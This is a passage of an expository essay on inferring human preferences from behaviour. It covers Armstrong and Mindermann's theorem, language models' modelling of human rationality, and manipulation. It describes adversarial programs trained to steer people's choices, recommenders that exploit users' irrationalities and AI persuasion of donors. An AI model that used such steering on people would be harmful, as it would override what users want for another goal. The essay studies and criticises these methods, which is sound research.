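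A wrong assumption about precision can also do harm when the observer gets the direction of each preference right. Suppose Emma is careful in the morning, with a precision of 1, and tired in the evening, with a precision of 0.5. In the morning she values taking the stairs over the lift by 1, and in the evening she values walking home over taking the bus by 1.5. An observer who assumes a precision of 1 throughout will infer the first difference correctly but put the second at only 0.75. If he could help her with one of the two, he would choose the morning, although the evening matters more to her.

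Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied more general errors and reached one reassuring result and one alarming one: a model can be arbitrarily close to the truth about how people choose and still lead to a very large error about what they want.

In their illustration, someone picks a point between 0 and 1, which we can think of as setting a heating dial. A single number θ represents whether she likes it cold or hot. The observer sees her set the dial to 0.9 and infers that she likes it hot. But suppose that people who like the cold are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose a setting within a certain interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth of the dial wide, they do this less than once in a thousand times, so the model is almost right about them. Yet once we know about this quirk, a setting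 of exactly 0.9 is overwhelming evidence that she likes the cold.

People do not have quirks that happen to sit on exactly the choices an observer records, and Hong and colleagues say that the case is unlikely in practice. Their reassuring result excludes it by a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if making something more valuable has made an option less attractive to a person, making it more valuable still cannot make the option attractive again. Under this condition,

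expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the assumed probabilities of the person's choices are from the true ones, on average over the situations she gets into, and c is a positive constant that comes from the condition. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2 or less. Halving D halves the bound, so better models of people give better guarantees.

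The researchers also tested this on ten volunteers, who played a game in which they had to steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The volunteers did not allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were flying well would tend to look for the pad in the wrong place. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect flying towards the way the volunteers flew, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign of a sudden large increase.

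This helps anyone improving a model of human error, but not an AI that has no such model yet. D compares what people do, given what they really want, with what the model predicts they would do *if they wanted that*. An observer who does not know what people want cannot calculate D. The reversed account of Ben predicts all of his nights correctly, yet by this measure it is about as far from the truth as a model can be. Hong and colleagues could calculate D because they had told the volunteers where to land. They also assume that the data determine a single reward function, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong's claim depends on.

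With the right model, it can even be easier to infer what irrational people want than what rational people want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone standing near a hole, with a reward on either side of it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An overoptimistic person heads for the larger reward despite the risk, so an observer who knows she is overoptimistic can infer her preference from this mistake.

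### Human judgement as the premise

People recognise one another's mistakes without knowing this mathematics. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them as much as to machines, so they must also rely on assumptions that they cannot derive from observed behaviour alone.

Armstrong attributes this to a shared capacity for empathy, which works in much the same way in everyone because people inherited it from the same ancestors. When Anna's sister and flatmate see her press the snooze button, they reach similar conclusions about what she wants. Anna uses the same capacity on herself, also knowing what she was thinking at the time, and usually reaches a similar conclusion. Because they agree, they all feel as if they had simply seen what Anna wants.

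The agreement is real, and almost complete in easy cases. Nobody who sees a red-faced man shouting and throwing punches thinks he is trying to be friendly. Armstrong accepts that we should generally trust such impressions when dealing with other people, but he worries about building them into a machine. People find it hard to explain how they judge each other, and their judgements may become unreliable in entirely new situations, which a powerful AI could easily create.

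People do not always agree on how to explain behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who asked Americans and Indians to explain the same behaviour. The Americans tended to point to the person's character, while the Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. Similarly, one observer might say that Ben lacks self-control, and another that anybody would scroll with a phone beside the bed. Both might agree that he wanted to sleep, but they would expect him to behave differently once the phone was in another room.

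Differences between cultures also suggest that people learn some of these premises rather than inherit them all. This is compatible with the theorem. A child who hears her mother say "he didn't mean to" learns something she could not have inferred from behaviour alone, because she believes what her mother says. An AI that treated the remark only as more behaviour to predict would learn nothing about mistakes from it.

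People within one culture disagree as well. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in Allais's problem about the certain million. Their subjects gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Other researchers have found that the order of questions affects what people say about their values. People are also partly blind to their own biases, so the person who made a choice is not always the best judge of it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a verdict on someone's rationality contains information about the judge, including where he grew up and how he was asked.

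An AI that relied on human judgement would therefore need to know whose judgement counted, and when. It could narrow this down by starting with what the person says about her own choices.

Feeling sorry about a decision afterwards is the most obvious evidence that it was a mistake. (In everyday English this feeling is also called regret, but so far we have used that word to mean a loss of value.) If Ben wakes up on most mornings wishing he had put the phone away, that is some reason to think he made a mistake. But people also feel sorry about good decisions that turned out badly. A woman who sells her shares before they double in price may wish she had kept them, although she had no way of knowing they would rise. Some people never feel sorry about bad decisions, because they were lucky or have forgotten what they hoped for. The evidence is strongest when someone feels the same way about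 the decision every time, however it turned out, and could have predicted that feeling beforehand.

Stated aims can mislead a predictor, because people announce them before they have to make the sacrifices those aims require. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) raises the concern that an AI will treat everything people say as speech acts, which are things people do with words. We already treat a dishonest politician's speech this way. We can often predict what he will say, but we do not take it as information about the economy. Without an assumption about when people are sincere, an AI could treat all human speech like that, including every psychology textbook.

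A commenter on the same post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Ben scrolls when the phone is beside him. If asked at noon whether he would like a rule that phones stay in the kitchen, he says yes. The commenter assumes that Ben's preferences are the same on both occasions, so any difference between what he does and what he approves of must come from bias. Racial bias is a promising case for this method, because many people who act on it would not approve of doing so.

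The comparison can show that there is a bias, but not whether it is in Ben's approval of the rule or in his action. Ben may approve of the rule because he wants to sleep and can see this clearly at noon. Or he may want to scroll, and approve of the rule because it makes him sound sensible. The commenter says that approval is typically less biased than action, or at least differently biased. Only the first claim would settle the matter, and it is a normative assumption. But it is a smaller assumption than a complete model of how Ben plans, and it seems to be right about many choices that people make in a hurry.

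### How many examples an AI would need

Nobody could label every human choice, so Armstrong considers how much a few labels might help. A programmer could tell the AI that people are at least weakly rational, that they often fail to think of an action they have never seen, and that a particular case of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, is a bias.

In his optimistic scenario, these labelled examples contain very little information, but they give the AI a rough idea of what people mean by a preference or a bias. It can then use the vast amount of information it already has, reading novels, encyclopaedias and psychology papers as evidence about preferences and biases, and learn the rest from there.

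In his pessimistic scenario, the labelled examples are too few because preferences and biases do not form separate groups. He thinks anchoring has much the same form as a taste. Seeing a number on a card makes a person willing to pay more for chocolate, and so does a pleasant flavour. Anchoring has much less in common with other biases, such as racial bias or the belief that one saw an event coming all along. The brain also uses the same machinery for different purposes, as when moral ideas about purity draw on the emotion of disgust. An AI that looked for the most natural way to divide human behaviour might therefore class anchoring as a taste. More labels would correct that mistake, but the AI could make others in cases the labels didn't cover.

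Greater intelligence would not help, because the problem has not been properly specified. People write for readers who already know what a preference is. Armstrong quotes a line attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would use her understanding of people to consider whether Herodotus really said it, what he had lived through, and whether he was exaggerating, instead of simply recording the line as a human value.

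### What language models have learned from text

Large language models, which learn to continue text, are trained on far more of the novels and textbooks Armstrong had in mind than any person could read. They offer some evidence about which of his scenarios is closer to the truth.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared predictions from models including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 with a large collection of people's actual decisions. Whether the models predicted people's choices or played the part of people, their answers were closer to expected value theory than people's real choices were.

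On that theory, a 50% chance of winning 100 pounds is worth 50 pounds, so someone who follows the theory will prefer the gamble to a certain 45 pounds. Many people would take the 45 pounds. A model that predicts they will gamble is wrong about what they will do, a mistake Armstrong's superintelligent AI would never make.

The other half of the study bears more closely on his claim. Liu and colleagues found that when the models had to infer something about a person from her decision, their inferences correlated highly with those of human observers. People also tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their behavior. So the models seem to have learned how people judge each other better than how people behave.

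This gives some support to the optimistic scenario, because the models learned, mostly from text, to attribute wants the way humans do. But they also learned the human habit of seeing more reason in other people's choices than is there. The models agreed well with human judges, but both may be making the same mistake about the real causes of people's choices.

Much stronger models have since replaced those 2024 models, so the result may not hold for 2026 systems. Newer research gives only indirect evidence. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models learned that people had chosen, for example, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, both invented currencies. The larger number is enough to explain the choice. Yet ChatGPT-4o, already an old model, responded in every case that people preferred Tenits. The models' own choices then favoured that currency almost as strongly as when people really had preferred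 it.

The model's reward function wrongly included a taste, when the amounts alone would have explained the choice. This mistake has nothing to do with how rational people are. An assistant that kept making it could give people more and more of something they had once picked for an unrelated reason.

Other recent studies ask how language models choose when the decision is their own.

- Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments that researchers had originally designed to reveal human biases. On questions of preference, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. On questions of belief, the advanced large models often gave rational ones.
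- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning pushed models towards maximising value, with only a weak form of the human tendency to mind losses more than equal gains.
- *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models' decisions generally fitted expected utility and did not reproduce the way people decide.
- *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), which reviews this literature, places models somewhere between human biases and economic rationality.

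A model may judge other people's choices differently from its own, as a careful accountant can know that her clients are careless. These studies would matter more if models judged people by analogy with themselves, as Armstrong thinks people do. Empathy works between humans because they are alike, but a model that chose more consistently than any human would judge humans poorly if it used itself as the example. None of the four results shows whether models judge people this way. Repeating Liu and colleagues' comparison on current models would be a better test.

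### Reporting a judgement and adopting it

Suppose a language model has learned human judgement perfectly. When asked about Ben, it correctly answers that most people would say he wants to sleep and makes a mistake whenever he takes his phone to bed. The model still might not act as if Ben wants to sleep.

Armstrong's superintelligent AI could likewise answer every questionnaire about bias as a panel of thoughtful humans would, and still use a reward function that implies Ben wants to do everything he does. Liu and colleagues' comparison measures how well models match human inferences, so it cannot show whether a system would use those inferences to decide what to do for someone.

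A system adopts human judgement as its standard only if that judgement changes the system's own choices. If it could either keep Ben scrolling or help him put the phone away, and nobody had asked for its opinion, its choice would be better evidence of its standard than its answers to questions about him. An observer would still need to assume something about how the system plans, because it might help Ben for another reason, such as being watched by its designers.

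Designers who train a system to adopt human judgement have to specify which judgement they mean. People who see a stranger take a certain 45 pounds over an even chance of winning 100 may assume that she had a good reason, and conclude that she needs the money tonight. After a psychologist shows them how common this choice is, the same people might say that she was nervous. A system that learned from their first answer would offer her a loan, while one that learned from their second might help her calm down and reconsider the odds.

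## Manipulating people without knowing what they want

Armstrong's superintelligent AI can manipulate people as perfectly as it predicts them. Manipulating someone can mean getting her to do something by controlling what she sees and hears, which we can call steering. An AI that knows a person's policy can steer her no matter what it believes she wants. In everyday speech, "manipulating" also implies wrongdoing. Whether that accusation is fair depends on what she actually wants, or perhaps on how the AI chose its methods.

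### Searching for an input

Suppose one company earns money when Ben scrolls and another earns money when he sleeps well. Both know that he scrolls only when his phone is within reach. The first company gives him an alarm app, which brings the phone to his bedside, and the second gives him an alarm clock. Neither needs to know whether he wants to sleep, because all five accounts of him predict the same response to each gift.

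In general, a system that wants a person to do b looks for the input that makes b most likely:

x\* = the input x for which P(b | x) is highest

Her policy supplies these probabilities, so the system needs neither a planner nor a reward function.

A guess about what people want can be useful to a system that knows only part of their policy. Gorman and Armstrong point out that when you learn about someone's preferences or irrationalities, you also learn a lot about their behaviour. A salesman who learns that a customer loves sailing can guess how she will respond to offers nobody has made her. But he may sell her just as many life jackets if she hates sailing and goes every weekend to please her father, because his guess only has to predict what she does.

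### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, turned this kind of search into an experiment. They first fitted a small neural network, with at most ten memory cells, to the choices of people playing a simple game. The network learned to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to control the game so that the network would behave in a particular way. They used the network because training the adversary on people directly would have taken far too long. Finally, they let the adversary control the game for new human players.

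In the first game, players chose between two squares on a screen and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It tried to get players to choose one square, the target, but had to put exactly 25 rewards on each square over 100 rounds. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards, too many to test them all, so the adversary learned from simulated games.

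In simulations, the adversary began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the player was choosing the target regularly, it used up the other square's rewards in rounds when she was unlikely to choose that square. If she switched to the other square, it briefly put more rewards on the target. Some players tended to go back to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. For these players, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

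The researchers had fitted the network to data from 484 people. The 157 new players chose the target 70 per cent of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards. The network chose it 76.4 per cent of the time.

The method depended on knowing the policy of the player being manipulated. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard learning program, and the program chose the target 73.4 per cent of the time. The model of human players chose the target 58.1 per cent of the time against that adversary, and the learning program chose it 55.2 per cent of the time against the adversary trained on the human model.

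The experiment shows that players can be steered, but it doesn't clearly show that they did badly, since someone who chose the same square in every round would have earned 25 cents whichever square it was. It also shows how steering can make people appear to have a preference. An observer who saw only which squares people chose, and assumed Boltzmann rationality with a precision of 1, would conclude that the target was worth about 0.85 more to them than the other square.

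The second game had 350 trials. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It placed more of the rare ones towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made players more careful. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Calling these errors assumes that the players wanted to follow the instructions, which is reasonable, but the adversary didn't need this assumption.

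In the third game, the human player received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some of them with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two programs to play the partner, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make both players' total earnings equal.

The selfish program repaid generously at first to gain the player's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. With 209 players, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The fair program, with 155 players, left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings. For example, if someone invested 10 units, the program received 30 and typically repaid around 30 per cent of them, so both ended the round with about 20.

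Both programs learned from the same model of human investors and differed only in the goals the researchers gave them. A model of someone's policy can therefore help a partner exploit her or treat her fairly, depending on the partner's goal.

Smiley faces and money work because people want them, so the experimenters relied on knowledge of preferences when they designed the games. But the adversary only had to model people's tendency to return to a square after seeing a smiley face there. In the second game, it offered no rewards at all.

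A more serious limitation is that the adversary may lead people into situations absent from the network's training data, where its predictions may be poor. Dezfouli and colleagues mention this risk, although they attribute some of the gap between simulated and human players to differences between the groups they recruited. The stakes were also tiny, and an adversary that can shift someone's choice from one square to another may not be able to make her change her job.

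### How much of people's policy current systems know

Each of these games needed its own network. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a single model, Centaur, for many tasks. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments written out as text. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, in tasks that range from gambling to memory.

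The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing and measured the probability each model gave to the choices those people made. Centaur did better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared. The table converts the average scores into typical probabilities (geometric means).

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised models |
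|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | not tested |

Centaur's extra training included no logic problems and no gambling tasks with exactly three options. The improvements are real but far from perfect prediction. Binz and colleagues also note that the data come mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations, and that Centaur does not yet account for individual differences such as age and personality.

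Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to find the experimental designs that would produce the largest effects. A manipulator would carry out the same kind of search, though psychologists would use it to plan studies. The search would work only if Centaur responded to changes in the experiment as people do.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, doubt that it does. They distinguish between predicting a person's next choice from her previous ones and producing a series of human-like choices without hers to go on. Suppose one of two gambling machines pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the payout rates swap after 50 rounds. A model that predicts everyone will repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds. But if it plays the game itself, it will tend to stay with the first machine long after the swap.

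Such a model would be almost useless for steering people, because it implies that rewards don't affect what they do. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it adapted to the swap only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less well but adapted more like the learning model the researchers used as their standard.

They found a similar problem in a task from Centaur's own training data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have more chances to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that it earned about as many points as people in this task (54.12 against 52.78), but a similar average can come from a different pattern of choices. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur also kept using old rules and abandoned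 correct ones much more often than people do.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises another possible problem. If Centaur relies on regularities in how the experiments are written up, its predictions might fail when a manipulator changes the situation.

There is also newer evidence in Centaur's favour, from *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026). AI agents developed psychological theories from 50 experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories in ten experiments with people, and report that theories developed this way can generalise to humans. So Centaur's simulated behaviour seems realistic enough for some purposes, even if it gets particular effects wrong.

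Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour, but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms for how people think. This is a good objection if the aim is to explain people, but a model of behaviour is enough to steer them.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) shows where such a model falls short for judging people. It examines a task in which the chances of reward keep changing, so there is no list of correct answers. Some people plan using what they know about how the task works, and others mostly repeat what has paid off. The paper counts any move towards the second strategy as suboptimal in order to describe human errors. Without that standard, Centaur could still predict which strategy someone would use, but its predictions would not show whether that person was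 making a mistake.

Persuasion tests steering more directly than gambling tasks do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation counts as a success whether the donor cared about the cause or just wanted to end the conversation, so the systems could have achieved this result without a correct model of donors' preferences.

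### A video recommender with labelled irrationalities

Gorman and Armstrong's simulation shows what can happen when a system steers people towards something they do not value. Each day, a recommender chooses one of 1,000 randomly generated videos for a user and earns a reward if she watches it to the end. Every video has five features related to preferences, such as genre and characters, and five related to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers, each given as a number between 0 and 1. The user has ten corresponding numbers for her tastes and her susceptibility to each trick.

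Let Δ_R be the distance between the video's preference features and the user's, and Δ_p the distance between their irrationality features. Then

P(she watches to the end) = e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Watching gives her a value of 10 − 100Δ_R², compared with 0 for whatever she would have done otherwise. The irrationality features affect whether she watches, but not the value she gets from it.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged their results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew all ten of a user's numbers and picked the video she was most likely to finish succeeded about 77 per cent of the time. It gave users an average value of about −2.4, so they would have been better off doing something else. An aligned recommender picked the video that best fitted the user's preferences. It succeeded about 46 per cent of the time but gave an average value of about +3.

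Two made-up videos with similar results show where the difference comes from.

| | Chosen to keep her watching | Chosen to suit her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Δ_R² | 0.13 | 0.035 |
| Δ_p² | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Chance that she watches to the end | 77% | 46% |
| Value to her if she does | −3 | 6.5 |
| Expected value | −2.3 | 3.0 |
| Expected value if the labels were swapped | −2.3 | −29 |

The first video matches her fairly well on both sets of features, while the second suits her tastes almost perfectly but has few of the tricks that would keep her watching.

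Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their preferences. In the simulation, this is true mainly at the start. A recommender that initially knows only a user's irrationalities exploits them at first, but serves her better as it learns her tastes. One that initially knows only her preferences shows her videos that suit her at first, but serves her worse as it learns which tricks work. Both move towards −2.4, the result for the recommender that knows everything. In the long run, users are better off only with the recommender that has a different goal.

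The simulation also starts with features already labelled as preferences or irrationalities. The formula for watching treats both sets alike, so a recommender with data only on which videos people finished could not tell them apart. The last row of the table shows how much depends on the labels. If the user loved cliffhangers for their own sake and her attraction to certain genres were the irrational habit, she would watch the same videos, but the "aligned" choice would be disastrous for her.

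An AI that assumed people were fully rational would treat all ten features as preferences, and so conclude that the recommender with the 77 per cent success rate was serving its users best.

The same question arises with real recommenders, but without labels. Gorman and Armstrong cite an experiment in which some clicks came from people who were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system built to maximise clicks would have made their trouble worse. The researchers compared clicks with users' ratings, which helps only if we assume the ratings are a better guide than the clicks to what people wanted.

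### When influence overrides what someone wants

When someone buys a product after seeing an advertisement, the advertisement may have informed her, or it may have got her to buy something she did not want. A program that observes the purchase may conclude in either case that she likes the product. Armstrong and Mindermann use planners and reward functions to distinguish the two cases.

In this model, an AI can leave a person alone or make her follow the policy that is best for some other reward function of the AI's choosing. It might do this with propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Her own policy already includes how she would behave after each of these.

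Suppose Farah saves 100 pounds every month. An AI could run a campaign that would get her to spend the money on lottery tickets instead. On each account in the table, she gets 1 in any month when she does what she wants and 0 otherwise.

| What Farah wants | Her planner | Regret in the year after the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| To save if there is no campaign, and to buy tickets if there is | Fully rational | 0 |
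| The same | Rational without the campaign; after it, buys tickets whatever she wants | 0 |
| To save in either case | Rational without the campaign; after it, buys tickets whatever she wants | 12 |

All three pairs predict what she does with and without the campaign. If she were fully rational and wanted to save in both cases, she would keep saving, so that pair doesn't fit her policy.

Under Armstrong and Mindermann's Definition 11, given a compatible planner and reward function, an AI overrides a person's reward function if its action puts her in a situation where her policy has high regret by that reward function. On the third account, the campaign overrides what Farah wants, and she loses 12. On the first, it changes what she wants, and she still pursues it competently. On the second, it takes away her ability to choose but, by coincidence, makes her do exactly what she now wants.

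Most people would choose the third account, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that any reasonable starting probabilities would make the altered reward function very unlikely. That is a normative assumption, and it isn't always right. If a friend takes Farah to the opera every month until she spends her savings on tickets, we might say that she has come to love opera. The lottery and the opera can have the same effect on her savings, and the three accounts have the same form in both cases. We judge the cases differently because we have views about how people come to value things.

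An AI that accepted the fully rational decomposition would have to conclude that nobody had ever overridden anyone's preferences, because under that decomposition people have zero regret even after brain surgery. If Armstrong is right that such an AI would make no mistake about the facts, it could not learn from any fact that it had manipulated anyone, even while it steered the whole human race.

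The definition has problems even when we agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that it has no natural default, so an AI that leaves a person alone may also count as overriding her. If Farah forgets to save in three months of the year, an AI that could have reminded her but did not has left her with a regret of 3. By the same standard, an AI might have to make people perfectly rational to avoid overriding them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

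High regret can also come from influence that nobody would call manipulative. For example, a chess master who plays well puts a beginner in positions where she makes serious mistakes. But if someone lied to Farah to make her save more, she could fairly complain that he had manipulated her, even though he would not be overriding her reward function.

### Bypassing and subverting reason

Philosophers usually define manipulation by how the influence works rather than by how much the person loses from it. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes the dominant view as being that manipulators bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities. These include her abilities to revise her beliefs in light of evidence, judge her options by her own values, and act on her conclusions.

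Brainwashing bypasses these capacities completely. Gorin discusses Alfred Mele's case of Beth, an academic whose dean hires psychologists to implant in her the motivation to work harder. But a manipulator often needs people to reason. Gorin imagines a candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious votes. This works only because voters conclude that he is like them and treat that as a reason to support him.

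Defenders of the dominant view can reply that the candidate subverts the voters' reasoning without bypassing it. Subversion is clearer in the case of a man who does not want to go to the theatre and sets off his companion's compulsion to check whether the stove is on. They turn back and miss the play. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor wants to put a patient off a treatment, though he knows she wants every possible one. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, instead of saying that 90 per cent do, and she refuses it because of the wording.

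We can't describe these cases as subversion without knowing what the two women wanted. If the first wanted to see the play, her compulsion belongs in the planner. If she wanted above all to check the stove whenever she thought of it, the man only reminded her. The patient's decision is a mistake if she cares about surviving and not about how the doctor phrases the odds. If we assume instead that she is fully rational, she wants to refuse treatments described in terms of deaths, and the doctor helped her act on her values. The dominant view therefore needs a decomposition as much as Armstrong and Mindermann's definition does.

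Gorin thinks the view is wrong even when we know what people want. In one example, a man who stands to inherit from his cousin gives the cousin the best arguments against God's existence, knowing that the cousin will take his own life if he loses his faith. The cousin reasons carefully and acts on his own values. We could still say that the heir subverted the cousin's reason, if reason is supposed to lead people to do what they really have reason to do. But that makes the standard even more demanding, because an AI would have to know what people ought to want as well as what they do want.

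Gorin's next two cases are meant to defeat this version too. In the first, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he gives her only sensible advice and sound arguments until then. He has to leave the country before he can tell the lie, so she has only benefited. In the second, a politician cares only about global warming. She campaigns for popular policies, which we can suppose are also the right ones, because winning will let her cut emissions, though most of her voters oppose that. Gorin says the man and the politician are both manipulating people, even though those people are responding to good reasons.

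Gorin argues that the man was already manipulating his friend before the lie, not just preparing to, because if she read his diary a year later, she could reasonably feel that he had been manipulating her all along. This seems right, but the example of the politician is less convincing, since candidates often support popular policies for mixed reasons and voters know it.

Gorin's manipulators all choose reasons for their effect and don't care whether the reasons are good. A system that searches for the input most likely to produce a donation also selects only for effect. If the most effective input is a true statement about malaria, the donor has a good reason to give, but the system would have used a false statement if it had worked better. An AI could therefore manipulate people without lying to them or exploiting their biases.

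This suggests a way to recognise manipulation without first deciding what the person wants, by looking at how the influencer chooses what to say. An AI's behaviour is also compatible with many reward functions, so we can't infer an AI influencer's goal from its behaviour alone either. However, engineers know more about how they trained an AI than anyone knows about how Ben came to scroll at night. Dezfouli and colleagues set their adversary's goal themselves, rewarding the program for getting people to choose the target square, whatever the reason. They could therefore tell that the program was indifferent to the players' reasons, but not whether the players were worse off.

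## Serving people whose preferences are uncertain

The companies that gave Ben an alarm app and an alarm clock could predict what he would do with them and didn't need to know what he wanted, but an assistant meant to help him does. Suppose that on nights when his phone is beside the bed, the assistant can move it to another room before he picks it up. It can predict that he will then sleep instead of scrolling, but it still has to decide whether this would help him.

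If Ben wants to sleep and gives in to the phone, moving it gains him 1. If he wants to avoid sleep, moving it costs him 1. Under the three degenerate accounts it makes no difference. If he wants exactly what he does, he gets 1 for scrolling and would also have got 1 for sleeping. If he wants anything but what he does, he gets −1 either way, and if he wants nothing, he gets 0 either way. So

expected gain = P(he wants sleep) − P(he wants to avoid sleep)

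Both of these accounts predict every one of Ben's nights correctly, so even perfect prediction does not show which is more probable.

The assistant can help without rejecting the degenerate accounts. Suppose it is 97 per cent sure that Ben wants to do exactly what he does. It gives 2 per cent to the account his friends would give, 0.1 per cent to the reverse of that account, and the rest to the other two. The expected gain from moving the phone is 0.019, so the assistant should move it if the trouble of doing so is less than that. The assistant is nearly certain that Ben is rational, but its decision depends entirely on the small probability that he isn't.

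This result depends on the numbers in the fully rational account, which assigns 1 to whatever Ben does in either situation. Another fully rational account could assign 1 to scrolling when the phone is in reach, 0.2 to sleeping when it is out of reach, and 0 to the alternatives. Moving the phone out of reach would then leave him 0.8 worse off. In this example Ben never chooses where the phone is, so the assistant cannot learn from his behavior which of these accounts is right.

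### An assistant that takes people to be rational

An assistant that is certain Ben is fully rational believes that he makes no mistakes, so it can help him only by giving him better options or by making it easier to do what he would have chosen anyway. If he tells it at noon to lock his phone in the kitchen, then asks for the phone at eleven that night, it follows both instructions because it believes he was right both times.

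For many purposes this is a good way to serve people. Someone who asks for black shoes usually wants black shoes, and does not want an assistant that questions the choice. But it can do harm when the assistant makes it easier for a person to make choices that serve her badly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such an assistant to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps and refills the bowl. The guest may be delighted, or she may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

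They turn this into a model of an online platform that cares only about its users' welfare. A user looks at one item after another. Her deliberate side gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Her impulsive side carries on to the next item with probability p, even if her deliberate side has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W to her elsewhere. If she visits at all, then on average

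items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wanted to see and the second covers the ones she went on to see because she could not stop. The table shows examples with v = 2 and W = 1.

| The platform's content | q | p | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
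| Holds her interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will put up with | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell the second row from the third. If it makes the content any more moreish than in the last row, visiting leaves the user worse off, so she stops coming. The platform sees visits grow longer and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only the moreishness, the setting that gives the longest visits always gives the user zero value.

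Moreish content is not always bad for people, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The user then does best when p is 0.5, with six items and a value of 6 per visit. Her visits keep getting longer until p is about 0.9, when she sees nearly 14 items and gains nothing. A platform that began with dull content would at first be right to treat longer visits as a sign of success, but it could not tell from the length of visits when this stopped being true.

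Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a browser plug-in that reordered content on the user's behalf would have to rely on her engagement if it had no other information. They suggest that even small amounts of other data could help. But they also assume from the outset that what the user's deliberate side wants is what she actually wants, which is a reasonable assumption but a normative one. If the pleasures of her impulsive side counted too, the third row of the table might be better for her than the first.

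### What people say about their feeds

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site when its algorithm chose their tweets than when they saw the newest ones first. An assistant that assumed these people were rational would infer that they preferred the algorithm's choices. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users whether they did.

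In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and they also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and rated whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

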